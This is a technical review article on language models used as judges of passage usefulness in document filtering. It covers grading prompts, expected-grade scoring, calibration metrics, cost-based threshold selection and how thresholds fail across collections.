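# Language models as judges of passage usefulness in high-stakes document analysis: thresholds, bias and reliability

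## How a language model scores a passage for usefulness

A language model can read a short passage from a large document collection and output a score for how much the passage would help a person answer a question or make a decision. Software then keeps the passages that score at or above a threshold and drops the rest. Engineers build such filters for collections that nobody has time to read in full, such as company reports, court disclosures and research literature. A language model used this way is usually called a judge. The term covers the model, its prompt, its grading scale and its settings, since changing any of these can change the scores.

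Suppose an analyst opens a firm's sustainability report with the question "What are this firm's CO2 emissions?" One passage explains why emissions matter, how the firm defines them and how seriously its board takes them. Another states that the firm emitted 41,200 tonnes last year. The first may well share more words with the question than the second, so a measure of textual similarity could rank it higher. Both passages are relevant because they concern the firm's emissions, but only the second, which answers the question, is useful. *UsefulBench* (Schimanski, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to introduce a dataset in which professional analysts graded relevance and usefulness separately.

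Information scientists drew the distinction long before language models existed. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, traces it to a 1958 conference on scientific information, where Brian Vickery separated relevance to a subject from relevance to what the user needs. In 1973 William Cooper named the two "logical relevance" and "utility", and argued that evaluators should judge retrieval systems by utility. Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, gives "aboutness" as the criterion for topical relevance, and lists usefulness in decision making and reduction of uncertainty among the criteria for utility. Relevance is a passage's connection to the subject of a question, while usefulness also depends on the person and the task. Once the analyst has the figure, the passage giving the figure loses most of its usefulness but is still just as relevant.

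### From the collection to the kept passages

Software first splits each document into passages, often a paragraph or a few hundred words long. A bad split can make good evidence unusable. For example, if the heading "tonnes of CO2" falls in one passage and the numbers below it in the next, neither passage alone is enough to answer a question about emissions.

A cheap search then picks out candidates, because running a language model over every passage for every question costs a great deal. Some searches count word overlap. The standard formula, BM25, gives a passage credit for each question word it contains, with more credit for rare words. Others use embeddings: a neural network turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers (vectors), and the search ranks passages by how close their vectors lie to the question's. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused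 Annotation*, describe both methods and point to a mismatch. Search engineers usually train for relevance, whereas a passage's value to a model that writes an answer lies in what it contributes to that answer. (The gain in one particular model's answer is that passage's model-specific utility, which can differ from its usefulness to a person.)

The judge model reads each candidate passage with the question and gives it a score, and the software discards passages that score below the threshold. The rest go to a human reader or to a second model that uses them to write an answer. Using a second model this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.

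Losses from the search and the judge compound. If the search finds 90% of the useful passages and the judge keeps 80% of those, the reader sees 72%. Testing the judge only on retrieved passages would measure the 80% but miss the search's losses. To avoid this when testing judges on corporate climate reports, Ni, Schimanski and colleagues (2024), in *DIRAS*, drew 30 passages per question from the search's top five results for each report and 30 from outside them, so that their labels also covered passages the search had ranked low.

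### What goes into the prompt

A judge prompt for the emissions question might read as follows:

> An analyst needs to answer the question "What are this firm's CO2 emissions?" Grade the passage below from 0 to 3.
>
> 0: unrelated to the question.
> 1: on the subject, but doesn't help answer the question.
> 2: contains part of the answer, or an answer buried in other material.
> 3: clearly states the answer.
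>
> Consider what the analyst is looking for, how well the passage meets that need, and how trustworthy it is. Output only the grade.

The board passage should get a 1 and the figure passage a 3. A long paragraph that covers energy, water, waste and emissions data should get a 2.

The method comes from web search. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) described how Microsoft's Bing team used GPT-4 to label search results, but they released no reusable software. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method as *UMBRELA*, an open-source tool that uses GPT-4o. Its prompt defines four grades much like those above and tells the model to consider what the searcher wants, how well the passage matches that intent, and how trustworthy the passage is before choosing a grade. The model must output only the grade, as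 an integer, without its reasoning. The prompt includes no worked examples. UMBRELA sets the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0 so that the model picks its most probable grade.

UMBRELA's scale mixes relevance with usefulness. A passage needs only to be related to the subject to get a 1, but it must offer some answer to get a 2. Researchers who need a yes-or-no label usually merge 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which puts the dividing line roughly where usefulness begins. The top grade is less suited to document analysis. UMBRELA reserves it for a passage that "only and entirely" refers to the topic, so a dense paragraph whose fourth sentence gives the exact emissions figure an analyst needs gets a 2, and a threshold of 3 would discard it. One version of the Bing prompt came closer to measuring usefulness by telling the model to imagine writing a report on the topic and to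 give a positive grade to any page it would draw on.

### One passage, a pair or a whole list

In pointwise judging, each prompt contains the question and one passage. In pairwise judging, it contains two passages, and the judge picks the better one or scores both. In listwise judging, it contains many passages, and the judge ranks them or selects from them.

The number of prompts needed depends on the format. For 100 candidates, pointwise judging takes 100 prompts, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that to 9,900, but helps offset position bias, the effect of an item's place in the prompt on the judgment. Listwise judging may take only one prompt or a handful.

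For setting a threshold, the form of the judge's output matters more than the cost of running it. A ranking puts the figure passage above the board passage but doesn't show where passages stop being useful, so someone has to cut every list at the same length. Ni and colleagues object that questions differ in how much relevant material they have. A report may contain two useful passages for a question about emissions and forty for one about climate strategy. A listwise judge that selects a subset does set a cutoff, but changing it later requires running the judge again.

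Experiments have not settled which format is most accurate. With GPT-4 as the judge, Ni and colleagues measured ranking quality at 88.5 out of 100 for their best pointwise prompt. Listwise prompts scored between 74.7 and 84.7, depending largely on how many passages the model saw at a time. *Iterative Utility Judgment Framework via LLMs Inspired by Relevance in Philosophy* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. When selecting useful web-search passages, the model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of completeness and purity) of 55.2% with listwise judging and 49.8% with pointwise. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports a test of GPT-4o on a related task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The model was right 90.5% of the time when it ranked the pair directly and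 88.0% when it scored each answer alone. A strong model probably benefits from having a second item to compare against. However, a movable threshold needs scores that mean the same thing for every passage, and only pointwise judging produces them directly.

### Turning the output into a number

The simplest method is to have the model write a grade, such as "2", which the software then reads. This works with any model that produces text, but a four-point scale allows only three thresholds that keep some passages and drop others, and large groups of passages tie. The output also sometimes fails to follow the format. Thomas and colleagues dropped 90 such results out of 96,000, which does no harm in an evaluation, but the same rule in a working filter would discard 90 ungraded passages.

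A model can give a finer-grained score by stating a probability. Ni and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reason, a yes-or-no guess on whether the passage helps, and a confidence between 0 and 1. "Yes" with confidence 0.9 becomes a score of 0.9, and "No" with confidence 0.9 becomes 0.1.

The third method uses numbers that the model computes anyway. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the point where the grade belongs, software can read off the values for "0", "1", "2" and "3" and rescale them to add up to 1. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, give the formula. If s_k is the logarithm of the model's probability for grade k, then

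p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and expected grade = Σ_k k × p_k.

If a model assigns passage A probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.25 for grades 0 to 3, the passage's expected grade is 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.90. Passage B, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.50 and 0, has an expected grade of 1.45. Both have a stated grade of 2, but a threshold of 1.5 on the expected grade keeps A and drops B. Schimanski and colleagues use a shortcut, multiplying the most probable grade by its token probability, which would reverse the order by giving A a score of 0.90 and B a score of 1.00.

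If "useful" means grade 2 or above, the model's implied probability that a passage is useful is the sum of its probabilities for grades 2 and 3, which is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. An expected grade of 1.90 out of 3 should not be read as a 63% chance that the passage is useful. The implied probabilities can be trusted only if the model is well calibrated.

The expected grade has done better than the stated one in most direct comparisons. Zhuang and colleagues tested Google's FLAN PaLM2 S on a 0–4 scale and found that replacing stated grades with expected ones raised average ranking quality on eight datasets from 0.44 to 0.50 (on a measure that runs from 0 to 1). Wang and colleagues compared the mean of the grade distribution with its single most probable grade for GPT-4o and three smaller models, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues,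 2026) tested newer but small models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the expected grade again usually agreed better with human ratings. In these last two studies the models rated summaries, chatbot answers and similar texts, so there is less evidence about passages than the number of comparisons suggests.

The advantage shrinks when a model reasons in writing before it grades, because nearly all the probability then sits on one grade. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues measured an average spread (standard deviation) of 0.103 for GPT-4o without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. This may explain why Ni and colleagues got opposite results for two models. GPT-4, which wrote its reasons first, ranked passages better by stated confidence (88.5) than by the token probability of "Yes" (80.9). A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned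 to answer without reasons, ranked them better by token probability (89.2 against 86.0). Another obstacle is that the providers of many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, as Zhuang and colleagues note.

No single rating scale is best for every model and dataset. Liu and colleagues tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was best for at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset. When they used labelled examples to choose the range and scoring method, they got better results on new data than with a fixed 1–5 or 1–10 scale.

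### How to measure a judge

Evaluators compare a judge's output with reference labels, which usually come from people. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 passages in a collection are useful, and a judge keeps 50 passages at a given threshold.

| | Useful | Not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Discarded | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a collection of 1,000 passages contains 20 useful ones, and the judge keeps 50 passages, of which 16 are useful. Recall is the share of useful passages that the judge keeps, 16 of 20 or 80%. Precision is the share of kept passages that are useful, 16 of 50 or 32%. Prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is the share of the collection that is useful, here 2%. Accuracy is misleading when prevalence is this low. The judge classifies 962 of the 1,000 passages correctly, but a program that discarded everything would classify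 980 correctly.

Prevalence varies widely with how a collection was assembled. In one set of sustainability reports that Ni and colleagues used, analysts had marked 595 of about 43,000 question–passage pairs as relevant, or 1.4%. In the pools for 301 search topics in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), UMBRELA with GPT-4o gave a grade of 2 or 3 to about 24% of passages. Precision rises with prevalence even when the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge in the table keeps 80% of useful passages and 3.5% of the others. At a prevalence of 24%, those rates would give a precision of 88% instead of 32%, so precision measured on a test pool with many useful passages is a poor guide to precision in an archive where they are rare.

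A judge is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20 of every 100 passages scored 0.2 should be useful. Expected calibration error is the average gap between score and observed frequency across groups of passages with similar scores, weighted by group size. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge. Suppose a judge gives 80 passages a score of 0.1, and 4 of them (5%) are useful. It gives another 20 a score of 0.8, and 12 of them (60%) are useful. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

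The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a useful passage and 0 otherwise. A useful passage given a probability of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the total before averaging, and one given 0.1 adds 0.81. The average over the 100 passages is 0.096, and lower is better. Calibration error and the Brier score can rank judges differently. A judge that gave every passage a probability of 0.16, the true share of useful passages, would have a calibration error of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.134, and it would be worthless as a filter because it gave every passage the same probability.

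AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the scores rank passages. It is the chance that a randomly chosen useful passage scores higher than a randomly chosen one that is not useful, with ties counting half. The judge in this example has an AUROC of 0.83, and the judge that gives every passage the same score has 0.5, the level of chance. Dividing every score by ten would leave AUROC at 0.83 but raise the expected calibration error from 0.08 to about 0.14, and a threshold of 0.5 would then keep no passages. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a passage scored 0.5 has a 50% chance of being useful.

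Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). In this formula, p_o is the share of passages on which the judge and the labels agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. In the table, p_o is 0.962. A judge that keeps 5% of passages at random would agree with the labels 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.932 of the time, so kappa is 0.030 / 0.068, or 0.44. Upadhyay and colleagues compared UMBRELA, using GPT-4o, with human assessors on five years of test data. They report kappas of 0.31 to 0.37 on four grades and 0.42 to 0.50 after merging the grades into two. Merging raises kappa because many disagreements are between neighbouring grades, which the four-grade kappa penalises as heavily as a 0 against a 3.

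With the same prompt, agreement with human grades varies widely between models. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) kept UMBRELA's wording and changed only the model. On the 2019 data, the four-grade kappa was 0.36 for DeepSeek V3, level with GPT-4o, but 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.11 for Llama-3-8B.

### What makes a use high-stakes

Kappa and accuracy give equal weight to keeping a useless passage and discarding a useful one, but the people who rely on the filter seldom can. A reader who meets a useless passage loses perhaps a minute before moving on. Many such passages do add up, and Ni and colleagues warn that related but irrelevant material can degrade a model's answers as badly as missing evidence can. But a useful passage that scores below the threshold may be the footnote in which the firm corrects its emissions figure, or the one email that decides a lawsuit.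 Losing it can do far more harm than any amount of wasted reading.

The loss is also hard to notice. The analyst who never sees the footnote still has a figure, and a model that writes from the kept passages will produce an equally fluent answer, with no sign that anything is missing. People rarely go back to the discarded passages, and even a deliberate check can easily miss the problem. In the collection of 1,000 passages, the four missed ones are among 950 discards, and a reviewer who read 50 of those at random would have about an 81% chance of finding none of the four.

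## Theory of the threshold: missed passages against wasted reading

Someone who can say how much worse it is to miss a useful passage than to read a useless one can calculate where the threshold should be. Let M be the cost of missing a useful passage, R the cost of reading a useless one, and p the probability that a given passage is useful. Discarding the passage does harm only if it is useful, so the expected cost is p × M. Keeping it wastes effort only if it is useless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × R. Keeping costs no more than discarding when (1 − p) × R ≤ p × M, which rearranges to

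p ≥ R / (R + M).

Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a wasted read, so M = 50R. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%, and a reader who follows the rule will open passages that are 97% likely to be worthless. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the rule for two-way decisions in general and gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

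Document retrieval researchers adopted the idea early. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* treats retrieval as a choice between keeping and discarding, and shows that the cut-off depends on the two losses and on how common relevant documents are. The US standards institute NIST later built the rule into its filtering contests, where teams had to select documents and not just rank them. NIST's *Filtering Track* slide gives a scoring formula that awards two points for each relevant document selected and deducts one for each irrelevant one. Selecting a document therefore raises the expected score when p is above 1/3, the threshold the rule gives for M = 2R. According to NIST's *Overview*, the 1995 contest used three such formulas, for high precision, high recall and a balance of the two.

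Both costs need to be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan shows how easily people get this wrong. Reading a useful passage also takes time. If that time counts as a cost, keeping any passage costs R, and the threshold becomes R/M. This raises the threshold only from 1.96% to 2.00% when M is 50R, but from 33% to 50% when M is 2R.

Small errors in the threshold add little expected loss. *StateComp* (2026), which applies the same rule to compressing the history of an AI agent, gives the expected extra loss from a wrong decision as (R + M) × |p − threshold|. If M is 50R, wrongly discarding a passage with a 3% chance of being useful adds about 0.5R, while discarding one with a 30% chance adds about 14R.

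Choosing M is the harder problem. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025, *LLM4SCREENLIT*) use a ratio of 10:1 for systematic reviews, in which researchers screen thousands of abstracts for relevant studies. They argue that the people who bear the consequences should set the ratio for each review, but that seldom happens. Of the 29 screening studies they examined, five claimed savings in work, and none of those five quantified the harm of missing relevant studies.

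A false match can also do more harm than a missed one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, describe a Meta feature that adjusts a person's social media feed on request, where one bad match can lead to repeated unwanted posts. They used an undisclosed judge model and kept only the posts it gave its top grade. In a human audit, 84 of the 89 posts it kept were fully relevant, but it rejected 92 of the 176 relevant posts in the sample. The sample deliberately included extra low-graded posts, and correcting for that gives a recall of roughly 76%. This threshold may suit a feed, but it would be a poor choice when searching for evidence.

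### What the common defaults imply

A threshold t on a true probability implies a ratio between the loss from missing a useful passage (M) and the loss from reading a useless one (R), even if no one chose that ratio: M/R = (1 − t)/t. The F1 values in the table are illustrations.

| How the threshold arises | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 50% | 1R |
| Maximising F1, when the best F1 is 0.8 | 40% | 1.5R |
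| Maximising F1, when the best F1 is 0.3 | 15% | 5.7R |
| Cost ratio of 10:1 | 9% | 10R |
| Cost ratio of 50:1 | 2% | 50R |

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if losing a useful passage is no worse than reading a useless one. It minimises the number of errors, and Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms use it implicitly because their designers aim for accuracy. If a lost passage (M) is 50 times as bad as a wasted read (R), discarding a passage with a 40% chance of being useful has an expected loss of 20R, compared with 0.6R for keeping it.

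We can't tell how a threshold at the middle of a grading scale weighs missed passages against wasted reading until we check how often passages with that grade are useful. Suppose a third of the passages with an expected grade of 1.5, the middle of a 0–3 scale, are useful. A threshold there would treat missing a useful passage as twice as bad as reading a useless one.

F1 combines precision and recall, and many engineers choose the threshold that maximises it. F1 equals twice the number of useful passages kept, divided by the total number kept plus the number of useful passages in the collection. Keeping one more passage, with probability p of being useful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that with calibrated scores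 the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, and so never above 0.5.

The weight that maximising F1 gives to a miss therefore depends on how good the judge is, not on the harm the miss does. It would imply M = 50R only if the best achievable F1 were about 0.04, which would make the judge nearly worthless as a filter. Whether a passage is kept also depends on the others in its batch, even though an email is no less valuable as evidence when the folder holds better ones. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. Maximising F1 keeps it if it is the most promising item in its batch, but drops it from a large batch in which everything else has a probability of 0.5.

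Two judges with the same F1 can also differ in the total harm their errors cause. In one review with 172 relevant abstracts among about 4,500, Madeyski and colleagues compared two older open models that both had an F1 of 0.31. Llama3-Athene 70B missed 125 relevant abstracts and wrongly kept 82 others. Llama 3.1 8B missed 90 and wrongly kept 281. If a miss counts as much as ten wasted reads, the smaller model does better, with a weighted error total of 1,181 against 1,332. The larger model does better if a miss counts as less than about six wasted reads.

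Some evaluators use F-beta, a version of F1 that can give recall more weight. In *TiAb Review Plugin*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026) chose the settings of their abstract-screening tool using F-beta with beta = 7, which weights recall about 49 times as heavily as precision. By the same argument as for F1, the threshold that maximises F-beta here is the best achievable score divided by 50, or about 2% for a good judge. Yet the team ran its main tests at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

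In their results for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a review with 280 relevant abstracts among 1,993, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raised recall from 88.9% to 97.5% and cut precision from 72.2% to 38.9%. The lower threshold found about 24 more relevant abstracts but also selected about 333 more irrelevant ones, or about 14 for each additional relevant abstract. It is therefore better if M is above about 14R.

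### Why a threshold fails on another collection

When prevalence, the share of passages that are useful, changes, so do precision and the balance between the harm from missed passages and the burden of wasted reading. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 passages are useful, and that a judge keeps 90% of them and 10% of the rest. It keeps 180 useful passages and 980 useless ones, a precision of 15.5%. If 2,000 passages were useful, the judge would keep 1,800 useful passages and 800 useless ones at the same rates, a precision of 69.2%.

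If M is 50R, the 20 misses in the first collection add up to a loss of 1,000R, and the wasted reading adds up to 980R. In the second collection, the 200 misses add up to 10,000R and the wasted reading to only 800R, so the reader could gain much more by lowering the cut-off.

The cost rule still gives 1/51 in both collections. What changes is the probability behind a given score, and a judge that sees one passage at a time cannot tell how rich the collection is. Elkan gives the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). If b is the prevalence where the scores were calibrated and b′ the prevalence in the new collection, then

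new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

Suppose a judge calibrated at 20% prevalence is used on a collection where prevalence is 2%. A passage with a score of 0.10 now has only a 0.9% chance of being useful, and the score that corresponds to the 1/51 threshold rises to about 0.20. An analyst who left the cut-off at 0.02 would waste a lot of reading. The opposite move is more dangerous. If the judge was calibrated at 2% prevalence and the new collection is at 20%, a passage with a score of 0.01 has an 11% chance of being useful, but a cut-off of 0.02 would exclude it.

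Kataoka and colleagues found that the precision of Gemini 3.0 Flash at a threshold of 0.5 fell with prevalence, as expected. Precision was 53.4% on the review with 280 relevant abstracts, where prevalence was 14.1%. It was 15% on a review of restrictive fluid therapy, where prevalence was 1.8%, even though the model made slightly fewer errors of both kinds there.

The share of irrelevant abstracts that the model wrongly kept also varied between reviews. On another review, with a prevalence of 2.0%, it kept half of them, and precision was 4%. Elkan's correction assumes that useful passages look alike in both collections and that useless ones do too. It cannot account for a new collection with many useless passages that closely resemble useful ones, so each new collection needs its own labelled sample.

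Changing the model can make a threshold unsuitable in the same way. Kataoka and colleagues told every model to include an abstract when in doubt, which builds into the score a preference for wasted reading over missed abstracts. At a threshold of 0.5, Gemini 3.0 Flash found 96.1% of the 280 relevant abstracts, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found 88.9%. This comparison used one dataset and one prompt, but it is reason enough to recheck the threshold after every model update.

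### When scores are not true probabilities

The threshold rule works only if a passage scored 0.02 has a 2% chance of being useful. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 10% of passages scoring below 0.02 are useful. An analyst who discards 1,000 of them would expect to lose fewer than 20 useful passages but would lose about 100. With M at 50R, that is a loss of 5,000R, whereas reading all 1,000 would have wasted only 900R.

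A high AUROC does not guarantee calibrated scores, because rescaling every score leaves the AUROC unchanged. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, argues that setting the optimal threshold requires calibrated probabilities, and that scores that only rank cases are not enough.

Recalibration translates scores into probabilities with the help of labelled passages. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

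p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

where s is the judge's score, often expressed as the logarithm of the odds, and a and b are the values that best fit the labels. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, while b shifts all of them up or down. With a = 1, the shift is the same correction as Elkan's formula for a new prevalence. Since the curve always rises when a is positive, the ranking stays the same.

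Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled passages by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of useful passages falls as the score rises. For example, if three groups of equal size have useful shares of 3%, 9% and 6%, the last two merge into one at 7.5%. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling and gives some passages the same probability.

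Both methods need labels for low-scoring passages, which reviewers rarely read, and a threshold near 2% requires many such labels. If 10% of discarded passages were useful, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly reveal the problem. But a sample of that size could not distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%, since the chance of finding exactly two useful passages is 18% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher.

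Reviewers often add useful passages to a small sample to have enough to learn from. This makes the fitted probabilities too high, so the threshold must rise to compensate. Under the formula in *StateComp*, a threshold of 1/51 becomes 1/6 when each useful passage is counted ten times.

An analyst can also search for a threshold directly, without using probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that tries each candidate threshold on labelled data and picks the one with the smallest total loss from errors. Conformal methods instead choose a threshold that keeps misses within a stated limit. None of these methods can improve a poor ranking, because every threshold treats a vital footnote and a page of boilerplate alike if they have the same score.

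### Why four grades give three cut points

Grading in whole numbers from 0 to 3 creates many such ties and leaves only three usable thresholds. The table illustrates this with 10,000 passages, 200 of them useful.

| Passages kept | Number kept | Useful ones kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 only | 100 | 59 | 29.5% | 59.0% |
| Grades 2 and 3 | 500 | 139 | 69.5% | 27.8% |
| Grades 1, 2 and 3 | 2,000 | 184 | 92.0% | 9.2% |

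A team that wants a recall of 80% has to quadruple its reading from 500 passages to 2,000, because the scale has no threshold in between. In this example, 45 of the 1,500 grade-1 passages are useful, or 3%. Under the cost rule, the team reads all the grade-1 passages if M is above about 32R, but reads the 8,000 grade-0 passages, of which 16 are useful, only if M reaches 499R. The threshold is therefore the same whether M is 40R or 400R.

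Meta's Dear Algo judge uses three grades, so its threshold can sit at only two points. In the 48,876 cases from which Wang and colleagues drew their sample, keeping only the top grade admits 67% of items, and keeping the top two admits 95%.

Expected grades and stated probabilities can break the ties, but a finer scale still needs a justified threshold. For one comparison, the Dear Algo team counted items that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, a threshold taken from an earlier internal quality review rather than from human labels.

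### Passages that depend on one another

The cost rule applies to each passage separately. Robertson (1977) showed in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* that ranking documents by their probability of relevance or usefulness is optimal only under certain assumptions, and identified treating each document separately as the main difficulty. *Probabilistic Retrieval* quotes Goffman's earlier objection that information in one document can raise or lower the value of another.

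A passage adds less when it repeats others. Suppose five passages in a sustainability report all give the firm's emissions as 41,200 tonnes, and each has a 90% chance of being useful when judged alone. The threshold rule keeps all five, although the last four add little. If the reader can read every passage that passes the threshold, the only waste is reading the four repeats, which is about 4R.

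Repetition does more damage when space is limited, because copies crowd out other evidence. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that each need two separate passages. An embedding search chose five passages per question. Adding near-duplicates to the candidates cut the share of needed passages it found from 79.0% to 52.7%. With a method that penalises similarity to passages already chosen, the share fell only from 78.2% to 74.9%.

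That experiment was a stress test, since half of the copies were made from the needed passages. When the only duplication came from splitting documents into overlapping passages, the share for plain search fell from 78.1% to 75.0%. When no duplicates were added, a strong penalty for similarity cut the share from about 79% to 48%. Brouillette and colleagues therefore recommend diversifying only when the chosen passages contain fewer distinct items than the question requires. High-stakes work calls for extra care, because two passages that look like copies may differ in the one figure that matters.

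*Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) gives an example with documents on several subtopics. Ranking by individual probability gives the shortest expected search if the subtopics are assumed to be independent. Without that assumption, a more varied ranking is better, even though it includes a less probable document.

Passages can also raise each other's value. Suppose one passage gives emissions as 12 tonnes per employee and another, sixty pages later, states that the firm has 3,400 employees. Together they show that total emissions are 40,800 tonnes. A judge given only the second passage and a question about emissions could reasonably score it near zero, but discarding that passage incurs the loss M.

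The cost rule can handle this if p is redefined as the probability that a passage is useful given the passages already kept. Once the reader has the figure per employee, the headcount passage's chance of being useful might rise from 1% to 60% (illustrative numbers). This works only if the first passage is kept when judged alone. If neither passage looks useful alone, judging passages one at a time will miss the pair in any order, and checking every pair among 1,000 passages would take 499,500 prompts.

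## Tests of calibration and of thresholds set from labelled examples

The cost rule for thresholds needs calibrated scores, which researchers can test by comparing a judge's probabilities with labels from human assessors. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Beyond Ranking* on Jev, a "decision model" that TypeSafe released in September 2026. (This Zhuang is not the first author of *Beyond Yes and No*.) Jev takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. TypeSafe promises that these probabilities are calibrated.

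The researchers gave Jev the four-grade scale that NIST's assessors had used for web-search passages. They scored each passage by adding Jev's probabilities for the top two grades, which require the passage to contain at least some answer. Of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9, the assessors had marked only 66% as relevant. Jev's expected calibration error over 2,786 question–passage pairs from 2021 was 0.21. The older FLAN-UL2, scored by its token probabilities, did about as badly, with 64% of its passages above 0.9 marked relevant and a calibration error of 0.25. Jev also gave 1,006 of the pairs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and 158 of those contradicted the human label. A relevant passage that scores 0 is rejected at any threshold above 0.

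Much of this error was in the scale of the probabilities, which Platt scaling can correct. A curve fitted on 2,257 pairs from the 2019 data reduced Jev's calibration error on the 2021 data to 0.10 and its Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147. Perplexity's open model pplx-decider reached a Brier score of 0.144 after the same treatment. The correction did not carry over reliably to other subjects. Across four collections that included COVID-19 research and news, the same curve raised Jev's average calibration error from 0.18 to 0.21. Those collections also counted lower grades as relevant, which may partly explain the failure.

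The wording of the question also affected calibration. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced the four-grade question with a simpler two-level one, Jev's Brier score worsened from 0.213 to 0.322, while its AUROC barely changed (0.861 and 0.855). Fitting a separate Platt curve for each wording brought the two Brier scores close together. An engineer who rewrites a prompt may therefore need a new threshold even if the ranking stays the same.

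*System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) found a similar effect in open decision models built on Alibaba's Qwen models. When asked whether a passage answers the query, decision models with at least 4 billion parameters were better calibrated than published models trained to rank search results. When asked a looser question about relevance, they lost that advantage, though their rankings hardly changed. Better calibration didn't make up for worse ranking. Among models of up to 9 billion parameters, the ranking models kept better passages at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

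Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports low calibration errors for choosing the better of two answers: 0.019 for the newer Jev 1.14, 0.024 for DReX-Max and 0.039 for Microsoft Decision-1. Relevance judgements are probably harder to calibrate because the correct probability also depends on where assessors set the boundaries between grades.

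According to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Jev was slightly underconfident on single yes-or-no questions. Cases where the right answer was "yes" often scored below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 missed them even though Jev ranked cases well. Tuning a threshold for each question on 1,000 labelled examples recovered much of the loss.

Calibrated probabilities may add little once an analyst has enough labels to tune a threshold. Zhuang and colleagues used Jev's corrected probabilities to choose how many passages to return for each question, aiming for the highest expected F1. This gave an average F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.630 for a single threshold tuned on the 2019 labels and 0.506 for always returning ten passages. Using the human labels to choose the best cut-off for each question would have given 0.778.

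### Stated probabilities and round numbers

Many judges are general-purpose chat models that write their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 such models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, behind Google's older Gemini 2.5 models. None of the 15 is among the strongest models of December 2026, and answering a question is a different task from judging a passage. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

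Token probabilities can be less well calibrated than stated ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two on 490 pairs of answers, where the judge gave the probability that the first answer was better. In the group with the highest stated probabilities, which averaged 0.88, the first answer won 76% of the time. In the group with the highest token probabilities, which averaged 0.98, it won 61% of the time. Across all groups, stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average and token probabilities by 0.27. The paper attributes this to token probabilities reflecting the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format.

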